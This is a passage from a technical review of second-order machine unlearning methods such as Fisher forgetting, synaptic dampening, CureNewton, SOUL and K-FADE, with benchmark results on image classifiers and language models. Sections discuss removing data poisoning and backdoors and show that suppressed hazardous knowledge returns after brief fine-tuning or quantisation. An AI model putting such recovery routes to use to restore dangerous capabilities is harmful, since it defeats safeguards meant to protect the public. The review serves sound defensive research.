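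Without the Newton step, however, nothing moves the weights towards those of a retrained model. The noise can only hide the difference between the two models, so the method works only if they are already close. Golatkar and colleagues made this more likely by pretraining a small network on related images. When they deleted 100 images from CIFAR-10, the error on those images rose from 0 to 23.3 per cent, close to the retrained model's 19.3 per cent. Test error was considerably higher, at 19.8 per cent instead of 14.6 per cent.

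Golatkar and colleagues also computed an upper limit on how much information about the forget set remained. It was below 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) for a small logistic regression but averaged 33,400 nats for the 100 CIFAR-10 images. Telling a scrubbed model from a retrained one takes about one bit, so the CIFAR-10 limit guarantees nothing useful.

Fisher forgetting did far worse in a later comparison, *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023). Using it to delete one of 20 classes from a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on the retained data to 5.8 per cent, about what guessing would give, compared with 82.1 per cent after retraining. It also took 13 times as long as retraining. One possible cause of the low accuracy is that the noise added to a weight grows without limit as its Fisher value approaches zero. The right κ also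 depends on the network, so better tuning might have prevented the collapse.

### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues' own method, selective synaptic dampening, changes only the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the data as a whole. Let Fᵢ(forget) and Fᵢ(all) be weight i's diagonal Fisher values on the two datasets. If Fᵢ(forget) > αFᵢ(all), the method multiplies the weight by

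min(λFᵢ(all)/Fᵢ(forget), 1).

Here λ controls how much of the weight is kept and is not a matrix damping term. All other weights stay unchanged. For most ResNet-18 tests, Foster and colleagues set α = 10 and λ = 1. With these settings, a weight whose Fisher value is 9 times as high on the forget set keeps its full size, while one with a ratio of 20 shrinks to a twentieth. Every selected weight loses at least 90 per cent of its size, although Foster and colleagues present the method as gentler than pruning. With the settings they used for face recognition, α = 50 and λ = 0.1, the loss is at least 99.8 per cent.

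The method depends only on the ratio of the forget set's Fisher value to the full dataset's, so an error that scales both equally cancels out. Because the full dataset includes the forget set, if both values are averages over examples, the ratio can't exceed the size of the full dataset divided by the size of the forget set. With a threshold of α = 10, a forget set that makes up a tenth of the data could never trigger any change.

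The results were often close to retraining. When Foster and colleagues deleted the rocket class from CIFAR-100, the method changed 1.7 per cent of the weights. The resulting model had zero accuracy on rockets and 74.5 per cent on the other classes, where the retrained model had 72.8 per cent. The method matched retraining less closely when similar images remained in the data. A ResNet-18 retrained without the sea images from a broader class still classified 91.5 per cent of them correctly because it had learned from related scenes, while the dampened network classified 75.4 per cent correctly. Foster and colleagues state that the method has no mathematical guarantee.

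### Newton steps with a degenerate Hessian

Influence-based unlearning also takes one large step, applying θ̂ + (H + λI)⁻¹Δ to a deep network, where λ is again damping. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the closely related Newton step, which uses the retain set's Hessian, on a FashionMNIST classifier with 20,728 parameters, small enough to use the exact matrix.

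The Hessian of a trained network is degenerate, meaning that many of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, so Bui and colleagues tried both damping and a pseudo-inverse. If g is the gradient on the retain set and the Hessian has eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues σᵢ, the length of the damped step is

√(Σᵢ (uᵢᵀg)²/(σᵢ + λ)²).

The pseudo-inverse sets λ to zero. Unlike the version Hong and colleagues used, it skips only the directions where σᵢ is exactly zero, so it still divides by tiny eigenvalues. If the gradient has a component of 0.001 along a direction with curvature 10⁻⁶, the pseudo-inverse moves the weights by 1,000 in that direction. Damping of 10⁻³, the value Bui and colleagues used, cuts this to about 1. But damping can enlarge the update if the exact Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Adding 0.001 to an eigenvalue of −0.00099 leaves 0.00001, and the multiplier's magnitude grows from about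 1,000 to 100,000.

Their own method, CureNewton, adds a cubic term, (L/3)‖δ‖³, to the quadratic estimate of the loss, where δ is the step. Setting the slope to zero gives

δ = −(H_r + L‖δ‖I)⁻¹g.

This is a damped Newton step whose damping grows as the step gets longer. In the flat direction above, with L = 5, the step is only 0.014. If the Hessian changes slowly enough compared with L, the cubic estimate is never below the true loss, so the step can't raise the loss on the retain set. The network's ReLU units violate that condition because their kinks make the Hessian jump.

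In the table, the first two columns of results are for deleting a random 80 per cent of the training data, and the last two are for deleting one of the ten classes. SCureNewton is a faster version that uses Hessian-vector products from small batches.

| Model | Length of step | Test accuracy, random deletion | Accuracy on deleted class | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 87.8 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
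| Retrained | not applicable | 84.9 | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| Pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Damping of 10⁻³ | 839 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| CureNewton | 0.36 | 85.2 | 1.4 | 88.7 |
| SCureNewton | 0.38 | 85.0 | 0.5 | 89.9 |

The pseudo-inverse and light damping both destroyed the network even though they used the exact Hessian, so the failure came from how they treated flat directions, not from approximating the Hessian. CureNewton avoided this failure, but perhaps only because it damped more heavily. Bui and colleagues list L = 5 for this dataset, so a step of 0.36 implies damping of about 1.8, which is 1,800 times their default. They did not report results for ordinary damping at that level, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the cubic term has any advantage over a well-chosen constant. CureNewton also still needs tuning, since a later test found that L should be above about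 70.

CureNewton took 104 times as long as retraining. SCureNewton took about 60 per cent of the retraining time, and a third of it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. But after five rounds of deletion with SCureNewton, that ResNet-18 still classified 17.0 per cent of a deleted class correctly, while the retrained model classified none of it correctly. Bui and colleagues leave a proof of certified removal to future work.

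### Tests that a model can pass without forgetting

Accuracy on the forget set is the most common check and the easiest to pass. Damping of 10⁻³ ruined the whole network, which brought accuracy on the deleted class down to 0.5 per cent, closer to the retrained model's zero than CureNewton's 1.4. Checking accuracy on the retained data as well would catch that failure, but would miss a network that still holds information about the deleted class and no longer outputs it. Golatkar and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting one row of a classifier's final layer, so that it could no longer predict the class. The table gives their CIFAR-10 error rates.

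| Model | Test error | Error on deleted class | Error on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained | 21.1 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Deleted output row | 21.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Training to raise the loss on the class | 20.2 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.7 | 100 | 2.6 |

By these figures, deleting the output row is almost perfect and Fisher forgetting is the worst of the three methods. But after the row is deleted, every earlier layer still holds what it learned about the class. When Golatkar and colleagues trained the models on the forgotten data again, those treated with the simple methods quickly regained perfect performance. The models treated with Fisher forgetting took longer, closer to the time needed by a model that had never seen the data.

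The correct accuracy on a forget set also depends on what is in it. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a retrained model should fail on a deleted class but do about as well as the original model on deleted random examples. In the second case, even a comparison with retraining may have little power to detect whether a model has forgotten the data. Bui and colleagues deleted random examples and measured how far each model's predictions on them diverged from the retrained model's. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.001, slightly closer to the retrained model than CureNewton at 0.002.

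Membership-inference tests use a model's outputs to infer whether it was trained on a given example. The usual version applies one rule to every example, such as a threshold on the loss. On Bui and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, this version was right 48.7 per cent of the time for the original model, no better than chance. The test detected membership only when they overtrained the network. Its accuracy was then 58.4 per cent for the original model, 54.0 for SCureNewton and 51.8 for the retrained model.

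A stronger test uses a separate rule for each example. Suppose an easy image has a loss of 0.05 if a model never saw it and 0.01 after unlearning, while a hard image has losses of 2 and 1. No single threshold classifies all four cases correctly, but thresholds of 0.03 for the easy image and 1.5 for the hard one do. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks with per-example rules were over 70 per cent accurate against two leading unlearning methods, while a common single-rule attack was below 60 per cent. Unlearning also made more than half of the retained examples easier to identify. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that, even with clean training data, unlearned and retrained models can respond differently to slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples.

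To find out whether the curvature approximation caused a failed test, researchers could take the exact step and the approximate one on the same small network, tune damping for each, and apply the same strong test to both. If only the approximate step fails, the approximation is the cause. If both fail, the loss was probably too far from quadratic, or retraining led to a different minimum. They should also test the original model, because if it passes, the test can't detect whether deletion worked.

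### Removing poisoned data

Poisoned data makes a better test, because researchers know what effect it should have and can check whether that effect is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example as the forget set. The types of poison included some that made a model misclassify chosen images and some that lowered its overall accuracy. No single method removed the effects of all the types, even with a fairly large compute budget.

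Their simplest poison adds random noise ξ to some training images, too faint to see and with no effect on accuracy. After unlearning, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each clean image's pixels, and then

I = gᵀξ/(s‖g‖),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model does not depend on ξ, I has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that trained on the noisy images has a positive mean. With 1,000 poisoned images, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 is unmistakable even though no single image gives much away. The test needs only one training run, whereas the strongest membership tests need hundreds.

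These results count against current unlearning methods in general, not against curvature approximations in particular. In one case a crude diagonal approximation did better than retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* considers an attacker who alters 1 per cent of the training data and a developer who finds only some of the altered examples. Retraining without those examples failed even when the developer had found 80 per cent of them, because the new model learned the same behaviour from the rest. Selective synaptic dampening, which uses the diagonal approximation, removed a backdoor when only 10 per cent had been found. This is probably because all the poisoned images share one trigger, so the weights that detect it have high Fisher values even on a small sample.

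This also reduced accuracy on ordinary data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) made the selection of weights less sensitive to outliers, which cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But success against one attack may not carry over to another. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that how well they removed poison varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned examples rather than to edit the weights, and then retrains without those examples. Errors in the curvature can then cause the search to miss some poison, but they can't damage the weights directly.

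## Removing knowledge from language models with second-order steps

Developers also use second-order steps on language models, usually to stop a model from producing certain material. In the most direct comparison of curvature estimates, K-FAC suppressed unwanted answers with much less damage than the diagonal approximation did. But the method did not erase the underlying knowledge, even though it used one of the best curvature estimates available. Nearly all of the suppressed knowledge came back after 200 steps of further training.

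### The Gauss-Newton step

As the first section explained, second-order unlearning changes the parameters by a multiple of G⁻¹g, where G is the GGN on the retain set and g is the gradient of a forgetting objective, L_F. This step maximises the rise in L_F for a fixed KL divergence on the retain set. For a small move δ, the rise is about gᵀδ and the divergence is about ½δᵀGδ. Setting the Lagrangian's gradient to zero gives g = μGδ, where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, so δ is a multiple of G⁻¹g.

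This derivation needs fewer assumptions than the one for influence functions. It does not require training to have reached a minimum and, as with the PBRF, using the GGN instead of the full Hessian causes no error. It does assume that both estimates hold over the whole step, and a large model still needs a compact approximation of G.

Suppose G is the example matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and g = (1, 0). The exact inverse raises L_F by one unit with the step (1, −0.9), which changes retained behaviour by 0.095. The diagonal approximation does so with the step (1, 0), which changes retained behaviour by 0.5. These values equal the two saliencies for deleting a weight of 1 in the pruning example, because the second weight again compensates for the first.

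Curvature cannot help if the unwanted knowledge depends on the same parameter directions as the retained behaviour. With g = (1, 1), both methods give the step (0.5, 0.5), which raises the retained loss by 0.475, the smallest increase possible for a step of this kind. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens may overlap with ordinary biology in this way.

Damping matters less in unlearning than in attribution because the developer chooses the step's length separately, so damping affects only its direction. In the g = (1, 0) case, λ = 0.1 raises the cost only from 0.095 to 0.098, and λ = 1 raises it to 0.196. By contrast, λ = 0.1 more than halved an influence score computed with this matrix.

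### SOUL and the diagonal approximation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, replaced the single influence-function update with many smaller steps, expecting the repetition to make up for errors in each one. Their method uses Sophia, an optimiser that keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average h of the GGN's diagonal. For each weight, the update is

θ ← θ − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε)),

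where η is the learning rate, γ and ε are constants, and clip limits the ratio to between −1 and 1. SOUL uses this step to lower the loss on the retain set and reverses its sign to raise the loss on the forget set.

Clipping prevents very large Newton steps in flat directions by limiting each weight's change to η per step. A clipped step depends only on the sign of the gradient, so Sophia makes little use of curvature for the flattest weights.

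Jia and colleagues tested SOUL with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a benchmark for making a model forget some of the invented authors it was fine-tuned on. The forget set covered 10 per cent of the authors. The table compares SOUL with first-order optimisation for three forgetting objectives. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the original answers as rejected ones, and its loss levels off as those answers become unlikely.

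| Objective | Forget accuracy, first-order | Forget accuracy, SOUL | Retain accuracy, first-order | Retain accuracy, SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on the forget set | 72.75 | 10.25 | 76.50 | 72.25 |
| Train on answers such as "I don't know" | 37.00 | 28.75 | 82.75 | 82.75 |
| NPO | 16.00 | 16.00 | 80.75 | 81.25 |

The original model scored 85.25 per cent on the forget set and 85.75 per cent on the retain set. SOUL's large advantage with the first objective disappears with NPO, so the choice of objective can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of curvature from that of clipping, which would require testing a version of Sophia with clipping but no curvature.

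### How K-FADE works

McKinney and colleagues call their method K-FADE. It takes between one and eight large steps, each computed as follows:

1. Take one part of the forget set, after dividing it into as many parts as there are steps.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC on the retain set at the current weights, and call the result Ĝ.
3. Compute g, the average gradient of the forgetting objective on that part of the forget set.
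4. Compute r = (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹g.
5. Add αr/√(gᵀr) to the weights, where α is the step size.

With light damping, dividing by √(gᵀr) makes the predicted KL divergence on the retain set about ½α², whatever the size of g, so the developer can set the predicted damage directly by choosing α. The method changes only some of the MLP weights. Including the forget set in step 2 generally made the method less specific.

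For TOFU, the forgetting objective is the cross-entropy loss. For hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues found that log((1 − p)/p) worked better, where p is the probability of the next token in the forget set. If p is 0.999, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that token's raw score is only −0.001, so the gradient is very small when the model is sure of the answer. The derivative of log((1 − p)/p) is −1 for every p.

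### Results on fictitious authors

McKinney and colleagues applied a single K-FADE step to Llama-2-7B, using K-FAC, and compared it with SOUL and SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO). In the table, overlap measures how similar the model's wording is to the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Utility combines several measures of performance on retained authors, real authors and world facts.

| Model, 10% of authors forgotten | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, real authors |
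|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without them | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| SOUL | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, using the probability each model gives to wrong answers relative to the right one. A p-value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the two models. P-values exaggerate the differences between methods, though K-FADE is still clearly the closest to retraining. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with the 400 questions in this split, the three p-values correspond to gaps of about 0.04 for K-FADE, 0.11 for SimNPO and 0.28 for SOUL.

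*SOUL* reports a forget quality of 1.00 for two of its variants because it uses the term for a different measure from TOFU's. Jia and colleagues compare one model's answers about forgotten and retained authors, and a high score means the answers differ. Their model answered one question about a forgotten author with a row of opening brackets. Such output scores well on their measure but badly on TOFU's, which compares the model with a retrained one that would give a fluent wrong answer.

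K-FADE's forget quality of 0.85 is also a best case. McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes and reported the run with the highest product of forget quality and utility, but ran SOUL and SimNPO with default settings. A developer could not choose the step size this way, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

K-FADE also failed to keep the retained behaviour nearly fixed. Overlap on retained authors was 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. The retained authors resemble the forgotten ones far more than real authors do, so the unwanted and wanted knowledge may share directions.

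A high forget quality doesn't guarantee fluent answers. After K-FADE was used to make a model forget 5 per cent of the authors, the model's forget quality was 0.87. When McKinney and colleagues asked it which genre one of those forgotten authors wrote in, it produced a broken string of variations on her name.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, taking four steps on biology papers and then four on cybersecurity texts. They used EK-FAC and a damping of 10⁻¹⁴, and changed only layers 3 to 6.

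They compared the result with two first-order methods. RMU disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, and ELM trains the model towards harmless, coherent responses. The last column shows the average KL divergence per token from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency, out of 10 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
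| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |

K-FADE, RMU and ELM all brought accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions the least. The data used to fit the curvature didn't include those instructions, so K-FADE preserved behaviour beyond the retain set. However, RMU and ELM differ from K-FADE in much more than curvature, so the comparison doesn't show how much EK-FAC contributed.

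The average KL divergence is also low despite severe damage on a few topics. The largest changes were on cell biology, virology and genetics. When asked the textbook question of how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model repeated "Ant" and closing brackets. RMU produced similar gibberish on prompts about viruses, while ELM damaged the model's ability to explain simple computer programs. A developer should therefore read the answers that changed most, as McKinney and colleagues recommend.

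### Comparing curvature estimates

The cleanest evidence about curvature comes from a smaller experiment by McKinney and colleagues. They computed one K-FADE step on Phi-1.5, a small language model fine-tuned on TOFU, with each of four matrices: the identity (which ignores curvature), the diagonal, K-FAC and EK-FAC. They tried a range of step sizes for each and plotted forget quality against the change in retained behaviour.

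K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both did far better than the diagonal approximation. The diagonal reached high forget quality only with step sizes that badly damaged utility and retained behaviour. This is as expected from the two-weight example, where the same amount of forgetting does about five times as much damage with the diagonal.

The test may still have understated how well the diagonal can work. McKinney and colleagues tuned the step size for every matrix but used one fixed damping value for each, 10⁻⁸ for K-FAC and 10⁻¹⁰ for the others. With λ = 10⁻¹⁰, a weight that hardly matters for the retain set can have a multiplier of up to 10 billion, so a few such weights could dominate the step. As λ grows, the diagonal step turns into the plain gradient step, which the experiment tested by using the identity. The experiment therefore covered the diagonal with almost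 no damping and, in effect, with infinite damping, but did not test intermediate values.

The result also doesn't explain SOUL's low score on TOFU. SOUL clips its updates, takes many steps and trains on the retain set throughout, while the Phi-1.5 test used one diagonal step with no clipping or retain-set training. To show that the diagonal approximation itself is the problem, researchers would need to tune λ separately for each matrix and repeat the test with clipping.

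EK-FAC's extra accuracy helped little here, although McKinney and colleagues found it less sensitive to the choice of damping than K-FAC. Fitting EK-FAC on all the data took about as long as retraining the model on the fine-tuning set. K-FAC, or EK-FAC fitted on fewer examples, was faster with only a small loss of specificity. Unlearning saves much more time when the unwanted knowledge comes from pretraining, but the result is then difficult to check against a retrained model.

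### Blocking the steep directions

A developer can also protect retained behaviour without inverting the curvature matrix. *CrispEdit* (2026), a method for editing facts in language models, uses K-FAC to find the steep directions and removes them from each update. In the two-weight example, removing (1, 1) from the gradient (1, 0) leaves a step along (1, −1). One unit of forgetting then raises the loss on retained data by 0.1, compared with 0.095 using the exact inverse. The method depends only on which directions are steep, so errors in the smallest eigenvalues do much less harm than they do when the matrix is inverted.

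*CurvDelta* (2026) uses the same idea for both learning and unlearning. On TOFU, it changed the model's predictions on the retain set much less than *CrispEdit* or full fine-tuning did. It also took less time and memory than *CrispEdit*, because it stores only the leading eigenvectors.

The paper also tested the quadratic estimate that all these methods rely on. K-FAC underestimated the KL divergence on the retain set, but its estimate rose and fell with the measured value as the settings changed. The estimate is therefore useful for comparing settings but not as an upper bound on the damage.

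K-FADE's results on hazardous knowledge suggest the same. Its eight step sizes add up to 0.028, so the predicted KL divergence would be at most about ½ × 0.028² ≈ 0.0004. The measured value on ordinary instructions was 0.029, more than 70 times as high. Part of this gap may be because those instructions differ from the retain set, or because of how the code scaled the curvature.

### Deleting memorised text

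*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses K-FAC to stop language models reciting their training data. The method doesn't need a forget set to compute the edit, because it relies on a difference in curvature between memorised text and general abilities.

A direction that a model uses to recite one passage can have high curvature on that passage and almost none elsewhere. Its average curvature over a large dataset should therefore be low, as it should be for weights that matter only for dangerous requests. Directions used for many texts should have higher average curvature.

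Merullo and colleagues fitted K-FAC to about 20 million tokens and rewrote selected MLP weight matrices in terms of its eigenvectors. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. K-FADE instead moves the weights along flat directions to make particular text less likely.

They tested the edit on OLMo-2, an open language model, using passages from its pretraining data and historical quotations that it could complete word for word. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which drops the smallest components of a weight matrix without using data or curvature.

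| Model and method | Passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| 1B, original | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.41 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.94 |

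K-FAC was far better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which none of the methods had used for training or tuning. It also had a clear lead over SVD on the smaller model. On the larger model, it led SVD by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 512 quotations. The K-FAC and SVD edits also changed different layers of the larger model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

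An experiment with an image classifier gives better evidence for K-FAC. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with wrong labels on a tenth of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. Both edits cut how often it gave those labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images after the K-FAC edit, compared with 58.9 per cent after SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent with K-FAC and to 67.8 per cent with SVD.

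The K-FAC edit also damaged some abilities of the 7B language model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one problem, the edited model reasoned correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent, and recall of rare facts, such as the names of chief executives, fell most. The edit barely affected logical reasoning or answers to questions that came with the relevant text.

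These side effects limit the method's use for safety. It removes weight directions along which the loss looks flat on average, so a developer cannot target hazardous knowledge and spare harmless rare facts. It might also weaken refusals, since dangerous requests are rare in ordinary text, but Merullo and colleagues did not test this.

### Replication with the exact Fisher matrix

K-FAC's errors could have created the apparent link between flat directions and memorisation. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, checked this by computing the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of small networks. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about the top 45 eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy on real images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy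 on the noise images fell below 30 per cent.

K-FAC's errors therefore don't fully explain the effect, which also depends on the layer and the data. The last layer showed no separation between real and memorised images. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels. The separation was clearest when they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled images only, and it broke down when they included the mislabelled images and considered all layers together. A developer editing a language model rarely has a dataset known to contain nothing the model memorised.

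Bernstein and colleagues also use a simple linear model to show why such an edit can remove useful abilities. A weak but informative feature can have so little variance that it mixes with the noise, and deleting the flat directions then removes both. If few labels are wrong, keeping every direction gives the best predictions. This might explain why OLMo-2 lost rare facts, though the linear model is too simple to establish that.

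Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning because the edit cannot delete chosen examples. They also tried a more targeted version, using the Fisher matrix of a single example. Removing the top nine eigenvectors for one noise image left accuracy on real training images almost unchanged, but reduced average accuracy on the noise images from 100 to 75.6 per cent. Targeting one memorised example can therefore damage others.

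### Suppressed knowledge after further training

McKinney and colleagues trained the unlearned Zephyr models for another 200 steps of eight texts each, and nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP biology returned. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the models treated with RMU and ELM. The K-FADE model resisted Wikipedia text better, but it did not withstand training on biology papers, even harmless ones. Training on 1,600 general texts or harmless papers is unlikely to have taught the models so much hazardous material, so most of it probably remained in the weights.

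A more accurate curvature matrix would not solve this problem. G measures how much a step changes the retained outputs, and g gives the direction that makes the unwanted text less likely. Neither measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights or how easily training could restore it. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect memorised text to resurface after further tuning.

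Second-order optimisation may even make suppression easier to undo. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared optimisers on a benchmark for forgetting news articles and the Harry Potter books, then stored the unlearned models' weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. The models unlearned with Sophia, the optimiser in SOUL, recovered the most forgotten material, more than those unlearned with the first-order optimiser Adam. Models unlearned with a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each update recovered less.

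Rounding may explain part of this. If neighbouring 4-bit values are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.001 to a weight usually disappears when the weight is rounded. Lang and colleagues instead suggest that noisier optimisers lead the model to solutions that tolerate changes to the weights. Their most robust optimiser estimates gradients only from differences in the loss. Unlearning with it withstood both rounding and retraining on the forgotten data, but did the most damage to retained knowledge. Alternating it with Adam gave a better balance. They did not test K-FAC, so it is unknown whether K-FADE's updates would survive rounding.

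A developer who keeps control of the weights can restore the suppression with little compute. McKinney and colleagues subtracted the original Zephyr weights from the unlearned ones and added the difference to a model after further training. This lowered the model's score on WMDP biology again, even when the further training had used the hazardous papers, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers could do this after every training run, but it would need to retest each model because adding the difference restores only part of the original suppression.
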